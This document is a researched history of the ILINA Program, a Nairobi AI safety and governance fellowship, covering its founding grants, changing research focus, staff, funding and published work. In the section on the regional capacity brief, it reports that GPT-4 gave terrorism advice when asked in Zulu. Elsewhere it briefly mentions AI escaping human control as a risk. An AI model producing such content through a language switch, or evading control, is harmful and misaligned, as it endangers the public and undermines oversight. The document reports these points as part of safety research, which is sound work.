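# The ILINA Program: its founding by Cecil Abungu in Nairobi and its history to 2026

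## How the program began: Cecil Abungu's career and the grant records

The ILINA Program, based in Nairobi, trains young Africans to do research on AI safety and AI governance. It teaches a seminar and runs a Junior Research Fellowship, in which recent graduates do a research project with a mentor. The program describes itself on *ilinaprogram.org* as a platform for Africans "to learn, conduct research and take action on AI safety". Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, started it with money from donors in the effective altruism movement. Nobody has published a full history of the program, and most of the evidence for how it began comes from funders' grant lists and short biographies of Abungu.

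Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many of its members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is broader, and in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* it means a risk of severe or even irreversible harm to people worldwide, such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made the largest known grant in ILINA's early history. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and ILINA has recently used the term specifically for preventing catastrophic or existential harm. AI governance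 covers the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and research on them.

### Abungu's training and early posts

Abungu studied law at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and took a master's in law at Harvard Law School. *Cecil Abungu*, his profile at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists both degrees without years. He also became a lecturer at Strathmore, a doctoral student at Cambridge and a research affiliate of CSER. The dates he took up these roles aren't public either.

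CSER's profile of Abungu does not show which posts he held when he started ILINA, or whether he was living in Nairobi or Cambridge at the time. It lists him all at once as a Cambridge PhD student, a Strathmore lecturer, the coordinator of ILINA and an affiliate of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group that has since become the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). CSER probably wrote the profile before that change, since it uses the group's old name, but ILINA already existed by then.

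His fellowship at the Legal Priorities Project is also hard to date. His mentor there was Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, a short entry among its fellows, his project was about how to govern AI in a way that addresses the core issues behind safety, security and ethical risks. The entry describes him as a Cambridge PhD student. Either the fellowship overlapped with his doctorate, in which case it may well have come after ILINA began, or someone updated the description afterwards.

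If Abungu worked with O'Keefe before setting up the fellowship, he was already a researcher in AI governance when he started a program on the much wider subject of effective altruism. If the fellowship came first, his own turn towards AI may have happened alongside the program's.

CSER lists Abungu's research interests as the part developing countries could play in governing catastrophic risks from AI, traditional African thought on the long-term future, and algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment of groups by automated systems. LawAI's team page *Cecil Abungu*, which is probably later, adds liability regimes for highly capable AI. Abungu evidently had more than one route into the subject, since algorithmic discrimination is a familiar topic for lawyers interested in technology and working on it doesn't require a commitment to longtermism.

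### Three grants, 2021 to 2022

The earliest firm date in Abungu's work as an organizer is 2021, when he was running a course on effective altruism (EA) for African students. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the EA movement, gave him $5,000 for it. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) wrote in the fund's public grant report, *May-August 2021*, that the money was for his own pay and the final meeting of an "EA course designed for privileged African university students". They reported that the fund decided on that round's grants between May and August 2021 and made the payout on 8 November.

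Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who was then one of the fund's managers, evaluated the application. The fund had recently begun handling requests from local, national and university groups outside a few locations that the Centre for Effective Altruism already covered. Shlegeris led that work, and he and his colleagues assessed local organizers by talking to them and reviewing their plans.

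Abungu's grant was the smallest of the seven local organizing grants in the report. The largest, $46,800, paid a full-time salary for a year of community building online and in Boston, along with some biosecurity research. The next smallest was $11,837 for six months of organizing in Malaysia. Daniel and colleagues gave no reasons for funding Abungu beyond the one-line description. They had shortened their explanations throughout the round because the managers were short of time. They also reported accepting 71 percent of applications, excluding those withdrawn or rejected after a first look, so the award is weak evidence that the fund thought the course exceptional.

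The request to pay for a final meeting implies that the course had earlier sessions, which must have cost little or been paid for with other money. Groups could apply separately to the Centre for Effective Altruism for money for room hire, advertising and food, but it is unknown whether Abungu did. The course's full budget therefore can't be determined from the $5,000.

The word "privileged" is odder, and the fund did not explain it. It probably refers to students at selective or expensive universities, whom an organizer might expect to go on to influential careers. The same round of grants also paid for outreach to "talented 16-18 year olds" in Britain, so choosing an audience for its prospects was not unusual.

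In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $294,000 to Abungu, nearly sixty times as large as the previous one, to organize a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for advanced undergraduates and recent graduates from across Anglophone Africa. Open Philanthropy describes its grants as recommendations because it advises other donors, chiefly the foundation Good Ventures, on where to give. It did not name the staff member who evaluated this grant.

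Open Philanthropy places the grant within its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". At the time of the award, the responsible team was called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). Open Philanthropy later renamed it, so the same grant can appear under an EA heading in one place and a catastrophic risk heading in another, which is not evidence that Abungu changed his plans.

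The team's stated aim was to find and support people who might become useful partners, critics or grantees. A student fellowship fits that aim closely, since it mainly produces people who go on to other work. Coefficient Giving still makes the argument behind that aim, that relatively few people study global catastrophic risks or work full-time to prevent them.

Compared with other grants that spring, $294,000 was a middling sum. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists an April 2022 grant of $58,141 to develop a course at the University of Illinois and another of just over $1 million for SERI MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. In March, the Atlas Fellowship received $5 million for scholarships and a summer program for students.

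A closer comparison is the EA Infrastructure Fund's 2021 grant of $50,450 towards an eight-week summer research fellowship in Cambridge. Daniel and colleagues put the number of fellows at ten. At that rate, Abungu's grant would have covered close to sixty people. This is only a rough comparison, because Open Philanthropy published neither the number of places nor the intended period of the grant. The money could equally have paid for staff or for several smaller rounds.

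In May 2022 the FTX Future Fund listed $160,000 for Abungu to write a book on longtermist ideas in historical African thought. The entry survives in an aggregator's copy of the fund's list and does not name an evaluator. The money was for the book rather than for ILINA, but it came within weeks of the Open Philanthropy award and from the same circle of donors.

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 as part of the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. FTX, the exchange at the centre of that business, went bankrupt in November, six months after the fund listed Abungu's grant. MalaysiaNow's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reported that some researchers lost promised money and others worried that they would have to return what they had already received.

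It is unknown whether Abungu received any of the $160,000 before the collapse or whether he finished the book, and no published copy has come to light. He did work on the subject, since CSER lists traditional African thought on the long-term future among his recent research. The early program's funders described the fellowship in the terms of a movement centred mainly in Britain and the United States, while Abungu was looking for concern about distant generations in African traditions. No syllabus from 2022 is available to show whether he taught any of this to the first fellows.

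### The founding date and the name

When ILINA was recruiting for a new round in early 2024, it had run its seminar and fellowship for two years, which puts the first round in 2022. The Open Philanthropy award fits this date well. It went to Cecil Abungu, who now coordinates ILINA, for a research fellowship aimed at the same kind of student in the same region. An April decision would have left just enough time to start a round in the middle of the year, as ILINA did in 2024.

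However, Open Philanthropy never mentions ILINA. Abungu may not have chosen the name when he applied, or the funder may have preferred a description to a name. Still, the person, purpose and timing match closely enough to treat the $294,000 as the program's founding grant.

The case for treating the 2021 course as the start of ILINA is weaker. Abungu ran the course, which taught effective altruism to African university students, only a year before the fellowship. The two funders were in contact. Daniel and colleagues reported that Open Philanthropy had given their fund $500,000, and they were working out how to avoid funding the same projects. It would have been natural for Abungu to test an idea with a small grant from one funder, then take it to the larger one with a completed course to show.

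But neither funder connected the two projects. The 2021 grant was for a course that was ending, and the fund did not mention a follow-up. The 2022 grant was for a research fellowship, which requires mentors, projects and several months of a participant's time. ILINA also counts its rounds from 2022, so it seems to exclude the course. The course was probably a forerunner, in that Abungu learned from it and may have found some of his first applicants through it. But the evidence does not establish that it was ILINA's first round, so 2022 is the better founding date.

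The evidence that Abungu founded the program is also indirect. CSER and LawAI both call him its coordinator. A supporter named Tzu Kit Chan commented on *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a later funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors discuss and fund projects in public. Chan gave his reason as "betting on the founder" and added that he knew Abungu's work. This was an outsider's passing remark, though Abungu was taking part in the same discussion. The grants are better evidence, because both the 2021 course money and the 2022 fellowship money went to Abungu by name and not to an institution.

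The grant records do not rule out co-founders, because a funder names the person who applies and takes responsibility for the money, not the friends or colleagues who may have helped plan the sessions. Neither funder mentioned Nairobi. The link to the city comes from Abungu's education and teaching at Strathmore and from the in-person seminar that ILINA later held there.

The meaning of the name is also undocumented. The program writes ILINA in capitals, as if it were an acronym, but neither its description of itself nor the profiles of Abungu expand or translate the name. Abungu appears not to have published an account explaining the name or his reasons for starting the program.

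For the first year, this report relies on the funders' one-sentence grant descriptions in place of a curriculum. They show what Abungu was funded to do, but not who attended or what he taught. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for a course on effective altruism, Open Philanthropy paid for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, and neither description mentions AI.

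## How the focus moved to AI: the calls for applicants

By 2026, ILINA was recruiting fellows only for AI governance and technical AI safety. Judging by its calls for applicants, research lists and seminar schedules, it made most of the move to AI between the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

No call for applicants for 2022 or 2023 has been found, so the pay, length and entry requirements of those rounds are unknown. ILINA labelled its 2025 seminar 4.0 and its 2026 round 5.0, which supports 2022 as the first year.

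There are only hints of what the early participants studied. Lalitha Sundaram spoke on biorisk and pandemic preparedness at the ILINA seminar, according to an undated notice from CSER. By early 2024, some alumni had gone on to a training program in animal advocacy and others to AI fellowships. CSER's *Existential Risk Dialogues*, a notice for a 2024 Cambridge Festival event, describes ILINA as a fellowship for Africans to work on "maximizing wellbeing today", reducing global catastrophic risks and making the long-term future go well.

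That mission was broad enough to cover almost anything an effective altruist might work on. ILINA's website now gives AI safety as the program's whole purpose. The stated mission no longer mentions present wellbeing or the long-term future, and it adds taking action to the earlier aims of learning and doing research.

### Four subjects in 2024

The ILINA Program advertised its 2024 round on the Effective Altruism Forum. Undergraduates could take a 12-week seminar between mid-June and late August, in person in Nairobi or online from anywhere in Africa. Recent graduates could apply for the fellowship, which consisted of the seminar followed by a mentored research project from September to November. According to *Application Open for ILINA Fellowship 2024*, the One Health and Development Initiative's repost of the fellowship notice, fellows needed an undergraduate degree by August and at least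 five hours a week for the seminar phase. The fellowship was remote, with some optional in-person meetings.

Fellows could work on AI governance, technical AI alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), animal welfare, or pandemics and biological risks. Two of the four subjects were already about AI, and among catastrophic risks, ILINA was most interested in those from AI and biology.

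Animal welfare was still a serious part of the program. The ILINA Program's *2024 ILINA Fellowship*, a list of research questions on that subject alone, called farmed animal welfare one of the more impactful areas to work in because the problem is large and the impact of work on it is relatively easy to track. It also said that the projected rise of intensive farming had made the subject more important in Africa. ILINA suggested six lines of research, including what drives the supply of and demand for farmed animals, what people in the Global South think about fish and insects, and how animal welfare affects poverty and food security. Answering most of these questions would require a fellow to find out how people in poorer countries live, farm and eat.

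### AI safety in the 2025 seminar

By the following May the seminar had no classes on animals or pandemics. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* lists nine weekly classes on AI safety governance and three on research methods, running from late May to early August. The first two classes introduced computers, coding and deep learning to people with no technical background. Participants then considered whether the most advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and why that would be morally bad. The remaining governance classes covered companies' safety policies, audits, the evidence needed to justify stricter rules, control of computing power and training data, access to information about AI systems, and legal liability.

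The syllabus left some room for doubt about the danger. One question for the third week was whether people overstate the risks, and the suggested readings included a discussion between Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype. The syllabus gave Africa less space. Abungu wrote that the course would not focus on a specific jurisdiction but would refer most often to the United States and the European Union. None of the required readings has Africa or the Global South in its title, but the optional readings included an article by Abungu and colleagues on why Global South countries should care about advanced AI.

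The research list for fellows that year had a similar emphasis. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* defined highly capable AI as "AI that can match or exceed human performance in almost all cognitive tasks". Software that only screens loan applications would fall far short of this definition, even if it did great harm.

ILINA also narrowed its definition of "global south countries". In the 2024 animal welfare list it had excluded only China, but in 2025 it also excluded the "Asian Tigers", which usually means Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. ILINA gave no reason, but these are rich economies, and Taiwan and South Korea are central to making advanced chips. One question on the 2025 list was what levers governments and people in the Global South could use to steer AI development towards safety. Excluding the Asian Tigers made this harder to answer, because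 control over chip production would have been an obvious lever.

ILINA also invited research on using existing law to prevent catastrophic or existential risks, on stopping people from using advanced AI for large biological attacks, and on making Global South governments more concerned about existential risk. It accepted ideas from an outside collection of AI governance topics, as well as any other strong project on preventing catastrophe. Three of the six entries mention existential risk by name. ILINA still touched on pandemics, but it now treated biology as something that AI might make more dangerous.

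This list covers only AI governance, but it doesn't establish whether ILINA had dropped animal welfare research in 2025, because the 2024 subjects had separate lists. No 2025 list for another subject has been found, nor has a full call for that year. The syllabus is better evidence, because fellows in 2024 had to attend the seminar. If the same rule held in 2025, a fellow working on animal welfare would first have spent nine weeks studying AI governance. ILINA had probably stopped recruiting for the other subjects by then, though only the change to the seminar is certain.

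### Seven governance areas in 2026

For 2026 ILINA split the fellowship into a governance track and a technical track. The terms come from *Junior Research Fellowship*, an AI-generated summary on an effective altruism opportunities board, so small details may be wrong. Applicants needed an undergraduate degree by August 2026. The governance track required a background in the social sciences or humanities, and the technical track required quantitative skills and Python. The seminar still took its own applicants, since ILINA used part of an online information session in February to explain how to apply for it.

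Little else is documented about the technical track. Its subject, according to the summary, was technical AI safety, and no list of suggested projects has been found. ILINA had already offered technical alignment in 2024, so the track wasn't entirely new.

The governance track is much better documented. The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* sets out seven areas:

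- **African AI policymaking** is about how African governments should regulate AI, given the evidence from their own countries, the policies of powers such as the United States and the geopolitical limits on their choices.
- **EU AI law and the Global South** deals with countries that borrow from the EU's AI Act. Fellows could study how to adapt its rules to places with different safety goals and less capacity to enforce them.
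- **Whistleblower protection** raises a problem of legal standards. Laws often protect employees who report a danger on the basis of a "reasonable belief", and it is unclear what counts as reasonable when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.
- **Misuse evaluations** are practical tests of whether people could use AI systems for purposes such as manipulation, surveillance, censorship or making biological and chemical hazards. Fellows would design the tests and run them.
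- **Threat modeling** means tracing the steps by which a harm could come about, in order to find places to interrupt them. Here the work would consist of literature reviews and probably interviews with experts.
- **AI agents** are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. ILINA wanted to know how the law of agency, contract and tort (civil wrongs) applies to them, and what technical guardrails should achieve.
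- **Legal doctrine** covers how far existing law can stretch to large-scale harms from AI, including who should be liable when a developer could hardly have predicted the harm.

Several of these areas grew out of subjects ILINA was already teaching. The 2025 seminar had covered liability, audits and parts of the EU Act, and using existing law for AI safety was on the 2025 research list. The bigger change was in how ILINA wanted fellows to approach governments in poorer countries.

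In 2025 the ILINA Program was looking for research on how to get those governments "to be more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI. The program assumed that they should be more concerned and wanted fellows to find out how to persuade them. A fellow could do this well by interviewing officials, or by studying how governments came to take other remote dangers seriously, without any information about AI's effects in the fellow's own country.

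In 2026 the ILINA Program observed that African policymakers increasingly saw a need for AI policy. Fellows were to guide them by turning test results and "primary data on the impacts of AI in African countries" into recommendations. If a fellow had measured how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, the study would have been a poor answer to the 2025 question, since bad medical advice is not an existential risk. In 2026 the same study could have supported a recommendation that health ministries test such systems in local languages before buying them.

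ILINA still wanted the policymakers to govern AI in line with "AI safety objectives". In 2025 it had defined the AI safety mission as preventing catastrophic or existential risks, and under that definition local data is a new way to pursue the same goal. But ILINA did not repeat the definition in 2026, and the word "existential" does not appear in the seven areas, so ILINA may have come to use "AI safety" more loosely.

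Even so, the change of vocabulary is weak evidence that ILINA's beliefs changed. In its later funding appeal on Manifund, ILINA asked for money to help Africans do "high-impact AI x risk work" ("x risk" is short for existential risk). It may have varied its wording to suit the audience, as donors on Manifund were more likely than law graduates to know the term.

### Pay and hours

The sums that ILINA offered its fellows rose over these years, but so did the amount of work.

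| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Mid-June to late August | Late May to early August | April to June |
| Fellows' projects | September to November | Unknown | August to November |
| Minimum hours a week on projects | 20 | Unknown | 20 |
| Payment to each fellow | $3,500 | Unknown | $5,000 |

The 2026 payment was 43 percent higher than the 2024 payment, but much of the increase paid for a longer project. If the 2026 projects began on August 1, they lasted about a third longer than those in 2024. At the minimum hours, and excluding seminar time, the payment came to about $13.50 per hour of project work in 2024 and a little over $14 in 2026. If the 2026 projects began in mid-August, the 2026 figure would be closer to $16.

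On Manifund, ILINA sought $12,000 for each fellow to match what other fellowships on existential risk from AI paid. It also sought money for travel to conferences and shared working periods. The $12,000 is more than three times the 2024 stipend, but the two amounts can't be compared directly because the appeal didn't include the fellowship's length or weekly hours. On the 2026 schedule, $12,000 would come to about $34 an hour. If fellows worked full-time over the same months, it would be about $17, only slightly more than before.

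### The objection about African harms

A program that trains Africans to study catastrophic risks from AI is open to the criticism that Africans have more immediate problems with the technology. Liz Orembo makes a careful version of this argument in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organization, and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She does not discuss ILINA. She criticizes the international discussions on AI safety and the AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, often under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them.

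Orembo distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and whether the people affected can challenge it. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, and a welfare system with no way to appeal. She accepts that the dangers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, deserve serious attention. But a model can pass every test of its capabilities and still do harm in a country where courts and regulators are too weak to correct its mistakes.

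The same reasoning applies to safety rules. A transparency report is useful where journalists, courts and data protection authorities can act on it, and Orembo argues that copying a reporting requirement into a country without them may achieve nothing or cause new harms. She wants African institutions to produce their own evidence about safety, perhaps through a regional institute under the African Union.

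ILINA's 2025 list is open to this objection, since none of the questions it wrote out is about harm from AI already in use in Africa. The 2026 areas address more of it. They include African researchers gathering data on the effects of AI in their own countries, which is close to what Orembo recommends. The area on EU law matches her point about copied rules almost exactly. Misuse evaluations could cover some of the harms on her list, particularly surveillance, but not harm from credit scores that lenders use as the designers intended.

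Threat modeling is the weakest answer, although its title mentions the Global South. Under that title, the ILINA Program asked for "particularly, harms that would not occur without frontier AI systems". Lenders and welfare offices can use much simpler software to exclude people, so most of Orembo's examples would not qualify. A medical translation error might qualify if a frontier model made it and no older system would have been used instead. A reasonable case for the restriction is that a small program can do more good on new dangers than on problems that lawyers and digital rights groups already study. But if the harm comes mainly from the institution using the software, as Orembo thinks, sorting cases by how advanced the software is will miss much of it.

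Applications for the 2026 fellowship closed five months before Orembo's article came out, so ILINA was not replying to it. But people around the program already knew the argument. In Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), her colleague Scott Timcke rejected the idea that AI safety is only a technical matter. He and Abungu had both just contributed to the paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). According to the AI4D research network's summary, *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, the risks it covers include lost jobs in outsourcing, electronic waste and the environmental impact of data centres. Abungu was one of 25 authors, so the paper is not a statement of ILINA's policy, but he had put his name to a broader account of AI safety before ILINA recruited its 2026 fellows.

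### What fellows worked on

The calls and lists record what ILINA hoped people would study, but fellows may have studied other things. JEPA Africa's *Amelia Midwa*, an undated profile of a Kenyan lawyer who was then a research fellow at ILINA, gives a rare example of an actual topic. Her subject was American tort law and AI governance, which fits the program's interest in liability but has no particular connection with African harms.

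ILINA did not explain in these documents why its priorities changed. It came closest in the opening of the 2025 syllabus, where Abungu wrote that AI was developing rapidly and could pose catastrophic risks. Donors' preferences, the mentors available and applicants' interests could also have mattered. ILINA also did not say how many fellows worked on each subject in 2024. If most of them had already chosen AI, the change in 2025 was smaller in practice than in the stated priorities.

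## Who runs the program now: staff, legal set-up and published research

Abungu still runs ILINA. He was its coordinator and a PhD student at Cambridge in December 2024, when the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a paper he had co-written. In about August 2026 he was handling the program's fundraising. ILINA does not appear to have published a staff list, so the other names come from author biographies and event programs, which give titles but not pay or hours.

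### Scholars, researchers and fellows

Grace Chege and Gathoni Ireri have both been Junior Research Scholars at ILINA. Chege held the title when she spoke at a February 2025 webinar held by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to Brookings' transcript, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). Ireri studies how policy could protect people from manipulation by AI. Her undated contributor profile at Tech Policy Press, *Gathoni Ireri*, also lists a psychology degree and a second job as a research assistant at the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative.

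ILINA has not published the terms of a scholar's post, but it looks like a continuing research job, whereas the fellowship ends with each round. Chege was a scholar when no fellowship round was under way, about three months after the 2024 projects ended and three months before the next seminar began. She may have been a former fellow who stayed on, though no biography confirms it.

ILINA has also given research roles to people who were not eligible for its fellowship. The 2024 fellowship required a degree by August, but Raqda Sayidali was a researcher at ILINA that December while still an undergraduate at Strathmore.

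After Abungu, Michelle Malonza has one of the longest documented connections with the program. She was already at ILINA when she wrote a 2023 paper with him and Sumaya Nur Adan, who was also at ILINA. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* argues that countries of the Global South can influence how the world governs catastrophic risks from AI. In February 2026, Malonza co-moderated a roundtable in New Delhi that ILINA helped to host.

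An organizer of that roundtable introduced Malonza as part of a research team with two other people, whose names appear as "Marie-Ira Ducunda" and "Gatoni" in Digital Watch's transcript, *Toward Collective Action* (2026). These are almost certainly Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a former ILINA fellow, and Ireri. The transcript doesn't name the team, but all three had worked at ILINA, so the program probably had at least three researchers besides Abungu in early 2026. It is unknown whether Chege and Sayidali were still there.

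### How money reaches ILINA through BERI

ILINA has a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that receives and administers money for it. In comments on his Manifund funding appeal, Abungu identified the sponsor as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American organization that supports work on existential risk.

In the appeal, ILINA described what it wanted to pay for. Manifund then approved the project, with a comment welcoming "more diverse fieldbuilding". Abungu asked how to get the funds sent to BERI, and soon replied that he had worked it out. A sponsor such as BERI normally holds the money in its own accounts, pays the project's expenses when the organizer asks, and takes legal responsibility for spending the money on the agreed purpose. BERI and ILINA have not published their agreement, so their arrangement may differ.

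Fiscal sponsors often charge a fee. AI Safety South Africa, a research and training organization in Cape Town, set aside 8 percent of a fellowship's budget for fiscal sponsorship, according to its appeal on Manifund. BERI's fee is unknown, but if it charged ILINA the same share, donors would have to give about $13,000 to fund one of the $12,000 stipends in ILINA's appeal.

The approval came in about August 2026, since the comments were marked as four months old in early December. The total amount isn't public, and ILINA didn't give the number of fellows or a travel budget. Abungu asked about the transfer, which implies that some money was ready to send, but no public source confirms that BERI received it. The 2026 fellows were starting their projects at about that time and their stipend was already set, so ILINA may have wanted the money for the next round.

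A line about a three-week fellowship for making AI safety videos also appears with the appeal. That line probably describes someone else's project, because Manifund also shows it with the Cape Town appeal.

Fiscal sponsorship lets a small program accept charitable grants without first setting up its own charity. It also makes the program's finances harder to follow, because the sponsor's accounts cover many projects. It is unclear when ILINA began working with BERI. Open Philanthropy named only Abungu as the recipient of the 2022 founding grant.

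No record has been found of ILINA registering as a company or nonprofit in Kenya. It may not have needed to, although some groups with a foreign sponsor also register in their own country. Tech Policy Press describes ILINA as based in Kenya, and the program has taught in person in Nairobi, but no office address is public. The 2026 fellowship was remote with occasional in-person meetings, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, so ILINA could run much of its work without a permanent office.

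### What its researchers have argued

ILINA's researchers were studying catastrophic risks from AI before the program narrowed its teaching to that subject. Abungu, Malonza and Adan wrote their paper in December 2023, shortly before ILINA invited applicants to work on animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. The staff's research may have helped change the program's direction, though ILINA has not given this as a reason.

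A year later, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) published *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, the fullest statement of why Africans should care about advanced AI. It considers systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected to arrive within five to ten years. They argued that poorer countries would suffer more than others because many already have weak state institutions, recurring wars and economies that depend on cheap labour.

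Their economic argument starts with offshored work such as telemarketing and IT services. If AI can do this work, companies in rich countries have less reason to pay for it abroad. Better robots could then give them less reason to use manual labour and factories abroad. Poorer countries would lose export income, while most of the gains would go to the countries that own the technology and have the skills to use it.

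Abungu and colleagues also expected AI to make armed conflicts more destructive, help authoritarian governments stay in power, manipulate people on a new scale and push aside local cultures. The sixth danger was that developers might lose control of AI, which could have an outcome as bad as human extinction. The other five come mainly from how people and institutions use AI or share its profits, so the paper is closer to Orembo's concerns than ILINA's 2025 research list was.

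Abungu and his co-authors had less to offer on what these countries can do about it. Countries that are badly exposed to AI can still have little say over the companies that make it. The paper called on everyone who cares about the Global South to use whatever means they have to influence AI development, but accepted that poverty and conflict already take up much of these governments' attention and resources.

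At the Brookings webinar, Chege discussed one possible source of influence, open-access AI, as a way to make AI safer in Africa. She used the term for anything from paid online access to a model to the release of its components. Sharing models lets more people inspect them and hold developers to account, but she described two obstacles. Companies, mostly in rich countries, decide what to release and to whom, and their governments may press them to share less for national security reasons. African researchers also lack computing power, reliable electricity and funding.

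A company can cut off a researcher who uses its model online, but it can't take back a model the researcher has downloaded. Running a large downloaded model, however, requires the computing power that Chege said was scarce. Her webinar remarks closely match the subject of *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, a Brookings essay from the same project that she very likely wrote.

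Chege defined AI safety as work to prevent "societal harm from frontier AI systems", including present risks that could grow. This definition is broader than the catastrophic or existential harm in ILINA's 2025 research list. Another panellist, Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a student in Australia, took a very different position, arguing that the AI safety movement had failed because it pursued undefined futures and ignored present damage, such as the water and power that data centres use in the Pacific.

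In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) proposed a regional answer to the shortage of expertise. They wanted the new Africa AI Council, set up by an alliance of 40 African countries, to convene a temporary group of experts to agree on a common African position, then create a permanent task force to study risks and check that AI systems met its safety standards. Their main reason was speed, because plans for national AI governance often allow a year or two, and many countries have too few specialists to act sooner.

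They also gave evidence that testing language models only in English is not enough. Models make more false claims in African languages, and GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. A regional team could look for such failures once and share the results. Making companies fix them would be harder, because the task force would need powers from governments, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected the Council to avoid heavy regulation.

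In their brief, they suggested that the task force build on existing centres, including ILINA. Abungu runs the program, so this isn't an independent endorsement, and his byline identified him only as a Cambridge PhD student. They thanked Chege for her comments. By August 2025 the ILINA Program's homepage linked to the brief, the open-access essay, the CIGI paper and a shorter CIGI article on the same subject.

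Officials heard these ideas at the New Delhi roundtable, which ILINA hosted with AI Safety South Africa and the Tech Governance Project on 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit. In its announcement, *Toward Collective Action*, AI Safety South Africa promised discussion of neglected dangers, including catastrophic ones and the use of AI for cyber or biological attacks. Research ICT Africa also lists ILINA as a facilitator in *RIA at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

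The speakers gave much of their attention to more immediate problems. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's technology envoy, accepted that some scientists should study AI systems that escape human control, but argued that the real existential threats to Africa were to democracy, social harmony and people's control over their own lives. Chinasa Okolo, who had written the regional brief with Abungu, said databases of AI accidents record African cases poorly, which leaves governments without the evidence they need to regulate. ILINA was then recruiting fellows to gather that kind of evidence.

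### Abungu's changing biography

Abungu's biographies suggest that his own interests moved further into AI law. His CSER profile, probably the oldest, lists traditional African thought on the long-term future but not liability for AI. One version of his LawAI profile lists both. Another keeps liability but omits African thought and his CSER affiliation.

None of these versions has a reliable date. The simplest order for the two LawAI versions is that Abungu added liability first and dropped African thought later, since otherwise he would have removed the older subject and then restored it. Archived copies can't settle the matter, because a page's archive date is only the latest date by which its text could have changed.

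He may not have given up the older subject. His biography in the December 2024 CIGI paper lists intellectual history, which could easily include African ideas about future generations. A short profile has room for only a few interests, and LawAI had an obvious reason to prefer one about liability.

### Alumni and partners

ILINA told donors on Manifund that it had helped talented Africans start working on existential risk from AI, win places in leading fellowships and join major AI governance organizations. It did not name these people in the appeal or say how many there were.

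Iradukunda is the clearest case confirmed elsewhere. By December 2024 she had finished her ILINA fellowship and was studying for a master's in law at Harvard, where she was also a policy fellow with a student AI safety group. If this reading of the New Delhi transcript is correct, she was back with ILINA's research team just over a year later.

Elvis Cosmos, a Kenyan advocate, was an ILINA fellow in 2023 and developed a workshop for undergraduates on longtermism and the governance of outer space, according to ASLISpace's *The Crew*. The workshop is rare evidence of how widely the early fellows' subjects ranged. Cosmos later became a policy fellow at ASLISpace, which works on space. His biography describes the 2023 program as "inaugural", but ILINA's numbering implies that the first was in 2022. The first round may have run into 2023, or Cosmos may have misremembered.

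ILINA had only a small connection with the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which trained researchers in Cape Town in early 2026. AI Safety South Africa ran the fellowship, the Cooperative AI Foundation guided the research and found mentors, and the University of Cape Town provided facilities. The organizers named ILINA only as one of three partners they hoped to coordinate with in responding to AI risk in Africa. Ten fellows took part, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. There is no evidence that ILINA chose, taught or paid them.

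Profiles and publications show where people went and what they wrote, but not whether ILINA was the reason. The program told donors that it selects its fellows carefully, so many of them might have done well without it. Iradukunda's paper with Abungu, the program's coordinator, is the most direct sign of help, because it gave her a publication in the field. Her place at Harvard is much harder to credit to ILINA. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but ILINA has not published what either group went on to do.
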